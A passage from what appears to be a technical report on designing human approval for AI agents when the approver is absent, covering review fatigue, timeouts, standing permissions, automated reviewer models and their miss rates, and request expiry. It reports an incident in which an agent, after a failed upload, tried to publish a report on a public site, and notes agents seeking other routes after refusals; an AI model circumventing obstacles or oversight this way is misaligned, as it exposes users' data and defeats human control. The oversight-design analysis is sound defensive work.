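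These studies cover people who answer prompts as they appear or describe how they do so. None measured people clearing a queue of permission requests that had built up while they were away. Someone who reviews requests at 07:00 may do better because they aren't interrupting other work, or worse because they have forgotten some of what the agent was doing and can see how many requests are left.

The nearest evidence comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of coding agents' pull requests, made by 400 people over seven months. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79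 in their latest tenth. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects didn't rise over the same months.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that the agents' code got better. They also didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. They found no clear relationship between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it, which is their most relevant result for a delayed queue. The study shows that approvals can rise while waits get longer and comments get fewer, but it gives no reason to think the longer waits caused the increase.

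Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what fatigue would mean for the number of requests a system should send. This is a simulation with no human reviewers. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity *C* and then gets worse with each request. After *n* requests, reliability is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer's reliability falls from 100% to 20% between the 25th request and the 65th. In a queue of 96, the reviewer would therefore catch only one in five dangerous actions among the last 32 requests. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, many deliberately hard to judge. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest-looking 64% and allowed the rest automatically, 42% got through.

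Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people, so the exact numbers shouldn't be used to choose settings. The argument behind them is still useful, because every trivial request uses attention that the approver may need later for a dangerous one.

### Grouping and ordering the requests

A system can save some of that attention by grouping similar requests. Suppose 60 of the 96 requests fall into six groups of ten, such as ten edits to files in the same folder, and each group takes 90 seconds to review. The groups take nine minutes and the other 36 requests take 27 minutes, which halves the total to 36 minutes.

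When requests are grouped for approval, the approver may miss one harmful action among nine harmless ones. A group should contain only actions of the same kind with similar consequences, and the approver should be able to open it and remove an item. Approving a group should also cover only the actions in it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that some coding tools distinguish a one-off approval from permission for a whole session, and a button marked "approve all" could easily blur the two. Refusing a group is safer than approving one. If the agent misunderstood the job at 01:00 and made 40 requests on that basis, the approver can reject all 40 at once and lose little.

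Grouping requests can also reveal a danger that is hard to see when they appear separately. In the main example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine until the approver connects it with the earlier copying. Requests from one chain of work should therefore appear together, even if they use different tools.

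The order of the requests also matters. If the traveller's ticket was the first of the 96 requests and the screen shows the newest first, the approver reaches it shortly before 08:12, too late for a fare that ended at 08:00. Sorting by deadline prevents this if the deadline is when the opportunity actually ends. If every request instead lapses a fixed time after the agent made it, sorting by deadline is the same as sorting by age.

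A good review order starts with requests that will lapse during the review and where a lapse would matter, then moves to the most harmful or least reversible actions while the approver is still fresh. Sorting only by deadline would put a trivial request with ten minutes left ahead of a dangerous one with three hours left, and the approver might answer 80 others before reaching the dangerous one. The agent shouldn't set the deadlines that determine the order, because a confused or manipulated agent could get a quick decision by calling everything urgent.

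The most effective remedy for a backlog is to send the approver fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent the sensitive ones to people through Slack. At that rate, the approver would review about ten of our 96 requests, which would take roughly seven minutes. However, the approver would then depend on the model to identify which actions are sensitive.

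*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. It also suggests tracking how old requests are and how long reviewers spend on each one, and adding known bad requests to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. This last test is worth doing because a manager can't tell from a high approval rate whether reviewers are reading the requests.

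### What has changed since the request

The approver at 07:00 also needs information that someone answering at 23:00 wouldn't have needed. The original request describes the world as it was eight hours ago. A useful screen keeps that description and puts the current facts beside it. For the ticket, it might look like this:

| | When the agent asked, 23:00 | When the approver looks, 07:00 |
|---|---|---|
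| Price | €450 | €450, offer ends at 08:00 |
| Saving compared with booking later | €50 | €20 |
| Reason for the trip | Meeting in the calendar | Organiser has moved the meeting online |
| Refund | None | Unknown, airline's page did not load |
| Related requests | None | Aisle seat, waiting for this ticket |

The third row should settle the decision, but a screen showing only the original request would leave it out. The row on refunds shows why a failed check needs its own label. If the screen repeated the answer from 23:00 without one, the approver would think the software had confirmed it. Hossain and colleagues' design likewise shows missing evidence as missing and doesn't treat it as a sign of safety.

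Their interface also quotes the user's original instructions, names the exact action, and states in one sentence what that action would do combined with the agent's earlier steps. The approver can open the records behind that sentence. The software takes these facts from its own record of the agent's actions, not the agent's account of them. In the experiment, participants who used this screen approved 24.2% of unsafe actions, against 32.5% for those who saw the same facts as a log in time order, and they were about five seconds faster per decision. With only 20 people in each group, the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance. Where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups made seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

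An approval request most needs to state an action's effect when the command doesn't make it clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a program called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The problem is worse after eight hours, because the agent or someone else may have edited the file without changing the command. The approval screen should report whether the file has changed since the request.

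If the action itself has changed, adding a note to the request isn't enough. A fare that has risen to €470 is a different purchase, so the agent should withdraw the old request and make a new one.

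## What the agent does when no answer comes

The traveller may sleep through the notification at 23:00, and there may be no deputy entitled to answer it. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the software will do with the request if nobody answers.

Engineers say a system fails closed if it refuses an action when the approval process can't produce an answer, and fails open if it allows the action. The terms apply both to an approver who never replies and to an approval service that has crashed. Waiting is harder to classify. It fails closed in that the action doesn't run, but the request may never be approved or refused.

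### What silence is worth

A sleeping traveller hasn't read the request, so their silence provides no new information about their wishes. Silence would be some evidence of consent if they had read the request and chosen not to object.

Suppose the agent puts the probability that the traveller wants the ticket at *p*. Buying saves €50 if they do and loses €450 if they don't. On average, buying beats refusing only if

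50*p* > 450(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.9.

For a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*L* + *G*). If the airline refunded the ticket for a €20 fee, the threshold would fall to about 29%. If deleting backups would save €5 and a mistake would cost €10,000, it would rise to 99.95%. A single rule for unanswered requests across all tools will therefore be too strict for some actions and too loose for others.

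The agent itself estimates the probability used in this calculation, and a confused agent may estimate it badly. People may also object to an agent spending their money without permission, even if the purchases pay off on average.

### Refusing at once

Joshi compares immediate refusal in unwatched runs with looser defaults. The loosest lets a scheduled task do anything, so if the task reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions, it can act on them with full access to the computer and the network. Joshi's safer option allows edits to the project and commands that only read data, and refuses anything that would require asking the user. Joshi labels this rule "Believed", meaning that it rests on reasoning or incomplete testing, so it's a design recommendation, not an experimental finding.

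Claude Code's default for scripted runs, described earlier, mostly follows this approach. If a hook asks for confirmation and nobody can give it, Claude Code refuses the call and passes the hook's reason to the model. It also refuses calls that need confirmation from background subagents (helpers that the main agent starts), unless a hook decides for them. Claude Code also withholds the tool Claude uses to ask the user multiple-choice questions, unless the developer has connected something that can receive them.

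Developers can avoid some refusals by approving tools when they start the run. In an example from Anthropic, the developer allows only the tool that reads files, which is all the agent needs to summarise a file.

But scripted runs of Claude Code don't always fail closed. Without the option called "bare mode", they run a project's hooks and connect to its listed tool servers even if the user has never trusted the folder. Claude Code shows neither the usual trust dialog nor an approval prompt for each server in these runs. Bare mode ignores those hooks and servers, so it is the safer choice for running an overnight script on a stranger's code.

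OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, has a similar command for scripts. In the 2025 releases, the command never asked for approval. By default, it ran the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent could read files but not change them. An action that needed more access failed.

Immediate refusal suits requests that can't reach anyone, especially if the agent can finish without the action or someone can easily run the task again. It suits the ticket less well, because the traveller is away at 23:00 but could answer at 07:00, an hour before the fare ends. Joshi's rule is for a program with nobody at the screen, but a system with phone notifications and a saved queue has more options.

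### The dispute over timeouts

One option is to refuse the action if no one answers by a deadline. Joshi objects that a timeout "answers for the person", because it refuses the action even though the approver never said no. Waiting without a timeout avoids this, but the work may stall. Joshi also describes a compromise in which the system waits indefinitely and sends one reminder. In Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, nothing may answer a request automatically while the program is running.

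If a person started the work, the harness waits for that person to answer. The rule about unwatched runs applies when a timer started the work, and in that case the harness refuses the action. A job that someone starts before going to bed may therefore wait all night.

Waiting indefinitely may be the more common choice, but the earlier count of four out of five harnesses comes only from Joshi's notes, which don't record the versions or dates.

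Errico takes the opposite position. AARM requires a time limit whenever the system suspends an action because it lacks context. When that limit passes, the system must deny the action by default and may never allow it. AARM also requires a configurable time limit for actions that await a human, but Errico only recommends denial when that limit passes. Another rule keeps the action blocked until an approval decision arrives. Treating silence as approval would be hard to reconcile with that rule, though a vendor could argue that the timeout was itself a decision.

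Joshi's objection is strongest when a system records a timeout as the user's refusal. OpenClaw's design records it as "expired" instead, which at least leaves the question open for the agent to ask again. But asking again doesn't help once the opportunity has gone. If the request for the ticket lapses at 23:30, the traveller loses €50, as they would after a refusal.

Waiting indefinitely also affects the outcome. After 08:00 the fare no longer exists, so an open request has the same effect as a refusal, except that it stays on the traveller's list. The stall that Joshi fears also depends partly on design. If the system saves the request and lets the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, waiting does little harm.

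Waiting indefinitely for approval suits actions whose value and circumstances change slowly, such as deleting an old archive. Most other requests need a deadline, which should be set according to the action.

### When silence counts as yes

OpenClaw has a setting called askFallback for commands that need a prompt when no approval screen is reachable. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three values:

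- "deny" blocks the command and is the default.
- "allowlist" runs the command only if it matches a list of commands permitted earlier.
- "full" runs the command.

The middle value has little effect in the usual mode, where OpenClaw asks only about commands that are not on the list. If nobody is reachable, it checks the list again and normally refuses the command. The value matters more when an administrator has told OpenClaw to ask about every command, because the listed ones can then run while everyone is away.

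"Full" is the risky value, and a user can set it without thinking about absence. OpenClaw offers a one-line command that turns approval prompts off and also sets askFallback to "full". If the user later turns prompts back on but doesn't change askFallback, OpenClaw will ask for approval when someone is reachable and run the agent's command without approval when nobody is.

OpenClaw's designers regard approval by timeout as a fault to fix. Two settings conflict with their plan. The askFallback setting can turn a timeout into permission for a shell command, and timeoutBehavior can do the same for a plugin. Because people may already rely on these settings, OpenClaw plans to change them with a security review and a notice to users. Under the plan, askFallback may still help decide whether an approval request is needed, but once a request exists, a timeout must not approve it.

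A rule that permits a command in advance is standing permission, which somebody can inspect and revoke. Approving a command because nobody answered makes the decision depend on an accident, such as a flat phone battery. If an action is harmless enough to run after silence, the system shouldn't ask for permission. It can run the action and report it later, without using up the approver's attention.

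A window for objections is more defensible. The user agrees in advance that the agent may announce an action and carry it out at a set time unless they object. This only works if the user sees the announcement, so it suits a tidy-up planned for next week far better than a purchase at 23:00.

### Permission given in advance

Standing permission works best when it is specific to the decision the agent will face. "You may buy tickets" is too broad for the traveller. A useful permission limits at least the amount, the purpose and the time.

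In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents prove to sellers and payment companies that a user has authorised a purchase. The proof is a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allows. For "human not present" purchases, which happen when the user is away, the user signs an intent mandate in advance with conditions such as a price limit and a time. If an offer meets the conditions, the agent can buy without asking again.

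In the first published version, an intent mandate contains a description of the purchase in ordinary language and an expiry time. It can also name the permitted sellers and products, and require that the purchase be refundable. Suppose the traveller signs a mandate at 15:00:

| Limit | What the traveller allows | The ticket at 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to €500 in total | Passes, at €450 |
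| Purpose | One economy return ticket to Lisbon for the meeting | Passes, if the meeting is still on |
| Time | Until 08:00 tomorrow | Passes |
| Refund | Refundable tickets only | Fails |

Only the last limit stops the agent from buying the ticket, which spares the traveller the larger loss. The words "in total" also matter, because a limit of €500 per purchase would let a faulty agent buy three tickets at €450 each.

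Purpose is the hardest limit to enforce. A seller can check the price and the expiry time, but it can't tell whether the meeting has moved online. The signature proves that the traveller agreed to the conditions at 15:00, but not that they still want to go. A mandate therefore suits purchases whose reasons are unlikely to change, such as replacement printer ink, better than trips that may be cancelled.

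People often grant much wider permissions than this. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether those two shares are of all users or only of those who had written rules. Because an interpreter can run almost anything, a rule that seems to allow one program can in effect allow every program. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on, so that commands can't skip the classifier.

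OpenClaw lets a user limit a permission to particular arguments, for example by allowing Python to run only a script called safe.py. But an older rule that allows Python without this limit will still permit other scripts until the user removes it. Joshi warns of a related fault, in which an old "always allow" overrides a newer prohibition.

The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions. Joshi proposes storing them in a file the model can't write to, and showing the user what each one covers before saving it. Joshi also wants "always allow" to count as a single approval on a phone, where the screen is too small to show what the user would be granting.

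### Letting another model answer

An automated reviewer can answer at any hour. OpenClaw's "auto" mode checks its list of permitted commands and sends any command not on the list to a reviewing model before it asks a person. Claude Code's auto mode, described earlier, uses a classifier.

Codex has a similar feature, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026). When an action would cross the sandbox boundary, a separate agent reviews it in place of the user. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it sees, but as with human approvers, that rate doesn't show how many mistakes it makes.

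The reviewer gets a shortened record of the conversation, the relevant tool calls and the exact action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes four main kinds of action that the reviewer should block: sending private data to untrusted places, searching for credentials, weakening security broadly or permanently, and destroying things beyond repair. Codex's requests to control an app on the user's computer still go to the user for approval, so an overnight run can get stuck there.

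gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's published error rates for its classifier as of March 2026. The complete two-stage system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, an agent making 500 calls overnight would have about two wrongly blocked. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the second stage lowered that rate but raised the share of simulated data thefts that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

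By August, Anthropic had also tested the classifier on the dangerous commands shown to its paid testers, and on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports a much worse result. The researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied how many things an action could affect and how critical the system was.

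| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Actions it should have blocked | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real use, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Simulated data theft, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to paid testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Not given | 7% |
| Scenarios described by BestHub | 142 | 81% |

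These rates measure different things. The 17% comes from only 52 actions and is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from scenarios built to find where the reviewer fails, and BestHub notes that it doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions. Another model judged which actions were acceptable, though people verified its judgements.

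The classifier does well on plainly dangerous commands but badly when the danger lies in going somewhat further than the user asked. Overnight work produces many of these harder cases because nobody is there to say how far the agent may go.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which attackers used outside text to try to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, down from 19.03% with no reviewer. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the test provides little information about how much Anthropic's classifier adds. OpenAI's reviewer made a clear difference, though a competitor paid for the test and OpenAI has since released a new version.

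An automated reviewer is therefore a reasonable substitute for human approval when the danger of an action is clear from the command and its context, as with uploading a password file. It can't detect that the traveller has changed their mind. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What to tell the agent

After the system refuses or suspends an action, it needs to tell the model what happened, because the model will base its next step on that information. If the traveller refused the ticket, the agent should stop planning the trip. If nobody answered, the traveller may still want to go, so the agent should leave the decision until the morning.

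Joshi recommends that every refusal name its source and state that the action did not run. Joshi also wants messages about firm prohibitions to forbid workarounds. For the ticket, the messages could differ like this:

| What happened | What the message should make clear | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller refused | The traveller saw this purchase and rejected it | Drop it, along with steps that depend on it |
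| Nobody answered | Nobody has made a decision | Leave a note for the morning and do other work |
| A rule forbids it | No other seller or tool is acceptable | Stop and report the rule |
| A reviewing model blocked it | The reviewer's reason | Find a plan that removes the problem, or ask the traveller |
| The approval system failed | The system made no decision | Try the request again later |

Codex returns the reviewer's reasons to the main agent. OpenClaw notifies the main agent that a denied command did not run, so the agent stops waiting for a result. But OpenClaw does not notify subagents, so a developer who relies on them should check how the main agent learns that part of its work has stopped.

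Inaccurate messages can also cause trouble, as when early versions of Claude Code reported timeouts as rejections. Joshi describes a similar fault, in which a program that is shutting down answers its open requests with "cancel", which the model treats as a refusal. In Joshi's design, stopping the agent withdraws the open requests, and the harness sends the model a message that nobody refused them.

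Clear wording can't guarantee good behaviour. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the second attempt. The first obstacle was a technical failure, not a refusal, but the incident shows how an agent trying to finish a task can respond to an obstacle by trying a worse route.

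An attacker who has planted instructions in text the agent reads gains little from the agent being told that nobody is there, if the hold is outside the model. The purchase then stays blocked whatever the model knows. Joshi also suggests ending the run after several refusals, but does not say how many.

### What developers ask of their models

A hold covers only the actions somebody thought to include. For everything else, the outcome depends partly on how the model behaves when it is unsure and can't reach anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI publish guidance on this.

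In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to reduce the lost time, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making its choices "clear and reversible", and to keep working in the meantime. Anthropic also asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, and thinks pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

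In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, which covers acceptable side effects and when to ask for confirmation. When it is hard to define the end of a long or open-ended task, the scope should include a deadline, after which the model should stop anything that could have side effects unless the user renews the scope. OpenAI also encourages reversible methods, such as copying a file before changing it.

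Anthropic's guidance is mostly about using judgement to keep work moving, while OpenAI sets a deadline after which an absent user's permission expires. If the airline offers a free reservation that holds the €450 fare until morning, both companies would favour this third option for the ticket. The agent would preserve the saving without spending the money, and the traveller could let the reservation lapse.

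## Why requests expire and how long they should last

The longer a request to buy the ticket stays open, the more likely the purchase has become a mistake. An expiry time limits that risk because nobody can approve the request after that time. But an expiry time that is too early prevents purchases the traveller would have wanted.

### Four ways a request goes stale

A stale request can look exactly as it did when the agent made it, because what has changed lies outside it.

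Circumstances may change between the agent's request and the user's approval. For example, an airline might delay a flight so that it lands after the traveller's meeting has ended. The airline's system has the new time, so software can check it before anyone approves the purchase.

The user's purpose may change while a request is waiting for approval. For example, a user may no longer need to travel to a meeting because the organiser has moved it online. Software can detect this only if someone has put the change in a calendar or message that it can read. It can't detect that the user has decided not to go if they haven't told anyone.

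The policy or the approver's authority may change while a request waits. For example, the traveller's employer might cut its limit for a single flight from €500 to €400 at midnight. An agent may also keep notes written under a permission that has since been revoked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, warns that such notes can later be used to justify an action, because almost no system checks whether the authority behind them is still current.

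The agent's own plan may have changed while the request waited. At 02:00 it might have booked a train for the same trip, so a traveller who then approves the flight request pays for both the train and the flight. The agent may not notice that the request is out of date. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark in which agents frequently acted on outdated stored information.

None of these changes necessarily cancels the login credential the agent would use to pay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with a valid credential may act only if the right person has authorised that specific action, within the intended task and in the current context.

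Software that receives a report of a change can close the request before its deadline. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, lets new information about policy or circumstances end a deferral before its timeout. Requests still need a deadline because some changes go unreported.

### Staleness and replay

Replay means using a request or an approval again, or outside the occasion it was meant for. Suppose the traveller approves the purchase at 23:10 and the agent buys the ticket at once, but the airline's reply gets lost. At 23:11 the agent's software sends the same approval again. The fare, the meeting and the employer's limit haven't changed, but the second purchase is wrong because the traveller agreed to only one ticket. If the agent instead first uses the approval at 07:00, after the meeting has moved online, the approval is stale, but the agent hasn't replayed it.

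A deadline limits how long an approval can be reused or acted on after circumstances change. If the approval expires at 23:55, the agent can't use it in the morning, and neither can someone who copies it from a log. But both problems can still occur before the deadline. A meeting that the approved action depends on can be rescheduled at 23:11, and faulty software can repeat a purchase within a second.

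The direct way to prevent replay is to let each approval work only once. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that checks each approval before the action starts. EffectMatch rejects an approval that has expired or whose relevant facts have changed, and otherwise marks it as used, so a retry or a second copy of the program can't use it again. OpenClaw's design records the time of use with the same kind of compare-and-set that protects the approver's answer, so two attempts can't both succeed. Because approvals expire, the system needs to keep a record of a used one only until its deadline.

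Limiting an approval to a single use depends on reliable identifiers for tool calls. Joshi describes a fault in which a model's reply breaks off, the harness asks for it again, and the new reply reuses the identifiers of the abandoned tool calls. If the harness matched approvals by identifier alone, an approval for an abandoned call could release a different call.

A deadline for answering also doesn't limit how long the approval lasts. In CIBA, the protocol for asking through the user's phone, the provider sets one lifetime for the request and another for the access token that the agent's software collects after approval. The specification's sample responses use 120 seconds for both. The provider can also issue a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* points out that a refresh token serves no purpose when the user authorises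 a single transaction. If the traveller approves the ticket at 07:00, the approval only needs to last a few minutes.

### Working out a deadline

Suppose buying the ticket is right at 23:00, and the probability that it is still right after *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). The constant λ (lambda) measures how fast circumstances change. If half of such purchases would be wrong after six hours, the half-life is six hours and λ = ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 per hour.

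Buying gains *B* if the purchase is still right. It loses *L* if the request has gone stale, unless the approver or a later check notices. Let *c* be the share of stale cases they catch, and assume that catching one costs nothing. The average result of acting on the request after *t* hours is

*B*e^(−λ*t*) − (1 − *c*)*L*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)).

This is positive only if

e^(−λ*t*) > (1 − *c*)*L* / (*B* + (1 − *c*)*L*).

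Taking logarithms gives the time until which an approval is worth acting on:

*t** = (1/λ) ln(1 + *B* / ((1 − *c*)*L*)).

For the ticket, *B* is €50 and *L* is €450. With the assumed half-life of six hours, the results are:

| Share of stale cases caught, *c* | Time limit, *t** | Expiry of a request made at 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 minutes | 23:55 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 hours | About 05:30 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 hours | 08:00, because the fare ends before the limit |

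If neither the approver nor the later checks catch any stale cases, acting on an approval is worthwhile only when the purchase is at least 90% likely to still be right, the same threshold as for buying without an answer. By 07:00 that probability has fallen to about 40%, so acting on an approval then is worthwhile only if the approver and the later checks catch about 93% of stale cases.

These numbers are illustrative, because developers rarely know λ or *c*. A company could estimate λ by reviewing old requests of one kind and counting how many it would still want to carry out after an hour, six hours and a day. It could estimate *c* by adding known stale requests to the queue.

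The closest evidence on *c* comes from an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers with a full log caught only 67.5% of unsafe actions. Those actions broke the user's instructions, which isn't the same as going stale. But if the traveller did no better, and no later check helped, the time limit would be about two and a half hours and the request would expire long before morning.

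The formula also treats the risk of change as constant, but people rarely move meetings at 03:00, so most of the risk probably falls in the late evening and early morning. It treats the gain as fixed too, although the saving on the ticket may shrink overnight.

It is still a useful guide to how deadlines should differ between actions. The time limit doubles if the half-life doubles, and it also depends heavily on what is at stake. If the ticket could save €450 and a mistake would cost only €50, the limit would be about 20 hours even with no checks.

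A system can also set the deadline by estimating how soon an action could become unacceptable. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, divide the remaining margin by the recent rate of change. If the traveller will pay up to €500, and a €450 fare has been changing by about €10 an hour, the approval would last five hours. In the one simulated system where they compared performance losses, a fixed age limit caused a larger loss than any other method they tried. Their approach needs something measurable, such as a price, so it would not work for a meeting that someone may cancel.

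Shraga and colleagues also count an approval's age from when the system observed the facts, which is a good rule for any deadline. If the agent looked up the fare at 22:40 and made the request at 23:00, the facts were already 20 minutes old, and a 55-minute limit would end at 23:35.

### What published deadlines assume

Published expiry times range from two minutes to a week. Some are defaults, and others appear only in samples. The table includes another product that uses CIBA, documented in Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*.

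| Source | Time allowed for an answer | Status of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 120 seconds | Sample response in the CIBA specification |
| Ping Identity | 120 seconds | Default, with a maximum of 300 seconds |
| Auth0 | 300 seconds | Default, also shown in a sample response; developers can choose up to 72 hours |
| Temporal | 5 minutes | Default in a sample workflow; developers can change it |
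| Cloudflare | 7 days | Sample code |

The longest expiry time is 5,040 times the shortest, so no single value would be a sensible default for all approval requests. Each suits a different approver and action. Two minutes is enough for someone at a till with a phone in hand. Five minutes lets a developer see Temporal's example time out without a long wait. A week is reasonable for an expense claim, which usually stays valid that long.

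None of these values fits the ticket. The first four would end the request by 23:05, and a week would keep it open for more than six days after the fare was no longer available. Developers who copy a sample also copy its assumptions, so a framework would be safer if it made them choose a deadline for each kind of action instead of supplying a number.

Setting a longer expiry time may not be enough to keep a request open overnight. A request that must last from 23:00 to 07:00 needs 28,800 seconds, far beyond Ping Identity's maximum. Auth0 allows it, but uses phone notifications only for requests of up to 300 seconds. Longer requests have to use email, which Auth0 considers easier for an attacker to imitate.

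Reminders and handoffs to a manager also need to fit the deadline. Another sample, from Cloudflare, sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. On that schedule, the reminder about the ticket would arrive at 03:00, and the manager would get the request 15 hours after the fare had expired.

### Enforcing the deadline

A system should store a request's deadline as a fixed time, such as 07:30, so that a restart can't change it. If a program keeps an eight-hour countdown in memory, restarts at 03:00 and begins the countdown from eight hours again, the request stays open until 11:00.

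A request's deadline has to be checked against a single clock. At 07:31, a phone that runs three minutes slow shows 07:28, so its owner may think a request that expired at 07:30 has two minutes left. OpenClaw's design uses only the Gateway's clock. In CIBA, a request's lifetime starts when the provider receives it. If the agent's software starts counting only when the provider's reply arrives two seconds later, it will set its deadline slightly late. The provider still enforces the deadline by its own clock and rejects an expired identifier.

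The system should also check the deadline whenever a request is read or answered, as OpenClaw's design does. If an answer arrives after the deadline and the request is still marked "pending", the Gateway marks it "expired" in the same database transaction and returns that status to the approver. This check matters because an approval button can remain in a chat after its request expires. OpenClaw plans to update its chat messages once a request closes, but its connection to the messaging service QQ currently can't edit or delete them, so a QQ user may learn that a request has expired only by pressing the button.

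An answer can also arrive exactly at the deadline. If one part of the program accepts answers up to and including 07:30, and another part expires requests from 07:30 onwards, the outcome at 07:30 depends on which part runs first. OpenClaw avoids this by treating an answer that arrives exactly at the deadline as too late.

The code that runs after the wait must also handle an expired request correctly. After its seven-day wait, Cloudflare's sample processes the expense claim without checking whether an approval arrived. A later sample on the same page treats a missing approval as a timeout and stops. If the wait returns nothing at the deadline, as the later sample implies, a developer who copied the earlier sample would pay the claim after a week with no response.

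### Asking again

An "extend" button on a lapsed request would be convenient, but it would attach a new deadline to old facts. It is better for the agent to prepare a new request:

1. The agent checks whether its current plan still needs the action.
2. It looks up the present facts, including the price, the flight time and the traveller's calendar.
3. The harness applies the current permission rules, which may now forbid the action or name a different approver.
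4. The system creates a request with its own identifier, description and deadline, linked to the old one for the record.

After a CIBA request expires, the agent's software has to make a new one, and Auth0 asks the user again each time, even if the user has granted the same access before. The old request can still supply background, such as which flights the agent compared, as long as nobody treats it as permission. Similarly, Fernandez and colleagues recommend that a CIBA provider accept an expired identity token, which records a user's login, for a reasonable period, but only as a hint about which user to contact.

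The agent shouldn't ask again the moment a request lapses. If requests expired after five minutes and were renewed immediately, the agent would send 96 requests for one ticket between 23:00 and 07:00. The system could instead list the lapsed request and have the agent prepare a new one when the traveller opens the app. It should keep only one request for the ticket open at a time, since the traveller could approve two identical requests and buy the ticket twice.

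### What short deadlines cost

A short deadline can waste an agent's work and budget. When the request for the ticket lapses, the seat reservation that depends on it has to close too, and the agent may need to search for flights again. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording agents' actions, sets aside part of the agent's budget while an action waits for approval. If the approver rejects the action, the agent loses 20% of that amount. A timeout, where the developer has set one, counts as a rejection, so three lapses would use up at least 60% of the budget needed for the action, even though it never ran.

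Letting the ticket request expire before the traveller wakes costs little. In the model above, acting on it at 07:00 gains only about €6 on average if the approver and the checks catch 95% of stale cases, and loses about €250 on average if they catch none. By contrast, for an action that could gain a lot and do little harm, such as restarting a failed overnight report, a five-minute deadline would mostly prevent useful work.

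Repeated requests can also push people to loosen permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned on a mode that allows every action to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The study didn't measure deadlines, so it doesn't show how often expired requests were the cause. But every renewed request is another prompt, and someone annoyed by one tool's five-minute limit may turn off approval for every tool.

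Software may loosen permissions too, by using past approvals to decide what an agent may do in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against this because people may approve repeatedly out of tiredness. Short deadlines would make the record of approvals even more misleading. If two approvals lapse before the agent can use them, the traveller has to approve the same purchase three times, and the system may count the repeated approvals as growing trust in the agent. The study also reports that agents look for other routes after a refusal, which is another reason not to report a lapse to the model as a refusal.

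Better checks are one way to avoid very short deadlines. In the ticket example, catching 90% of stale cases instead of none extends the deadline by about five and a half hours, without sending the traveller any extra prompts.

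## Checks between approval and execution

Suppose the traveller approves the €450 ticket at 07:00, the approval lasts until 07:10, and the agent's software sends the purchase at 07:04. The approval is valid, but the purchase can still be wrong. The model may have rewritten the tool call overnight to buy from a reseller that gives no refunds. The fare may have risen at 07:02. Or the software may have bought the ticket at 07:01, lost the airline's reply, and be about to buy another.

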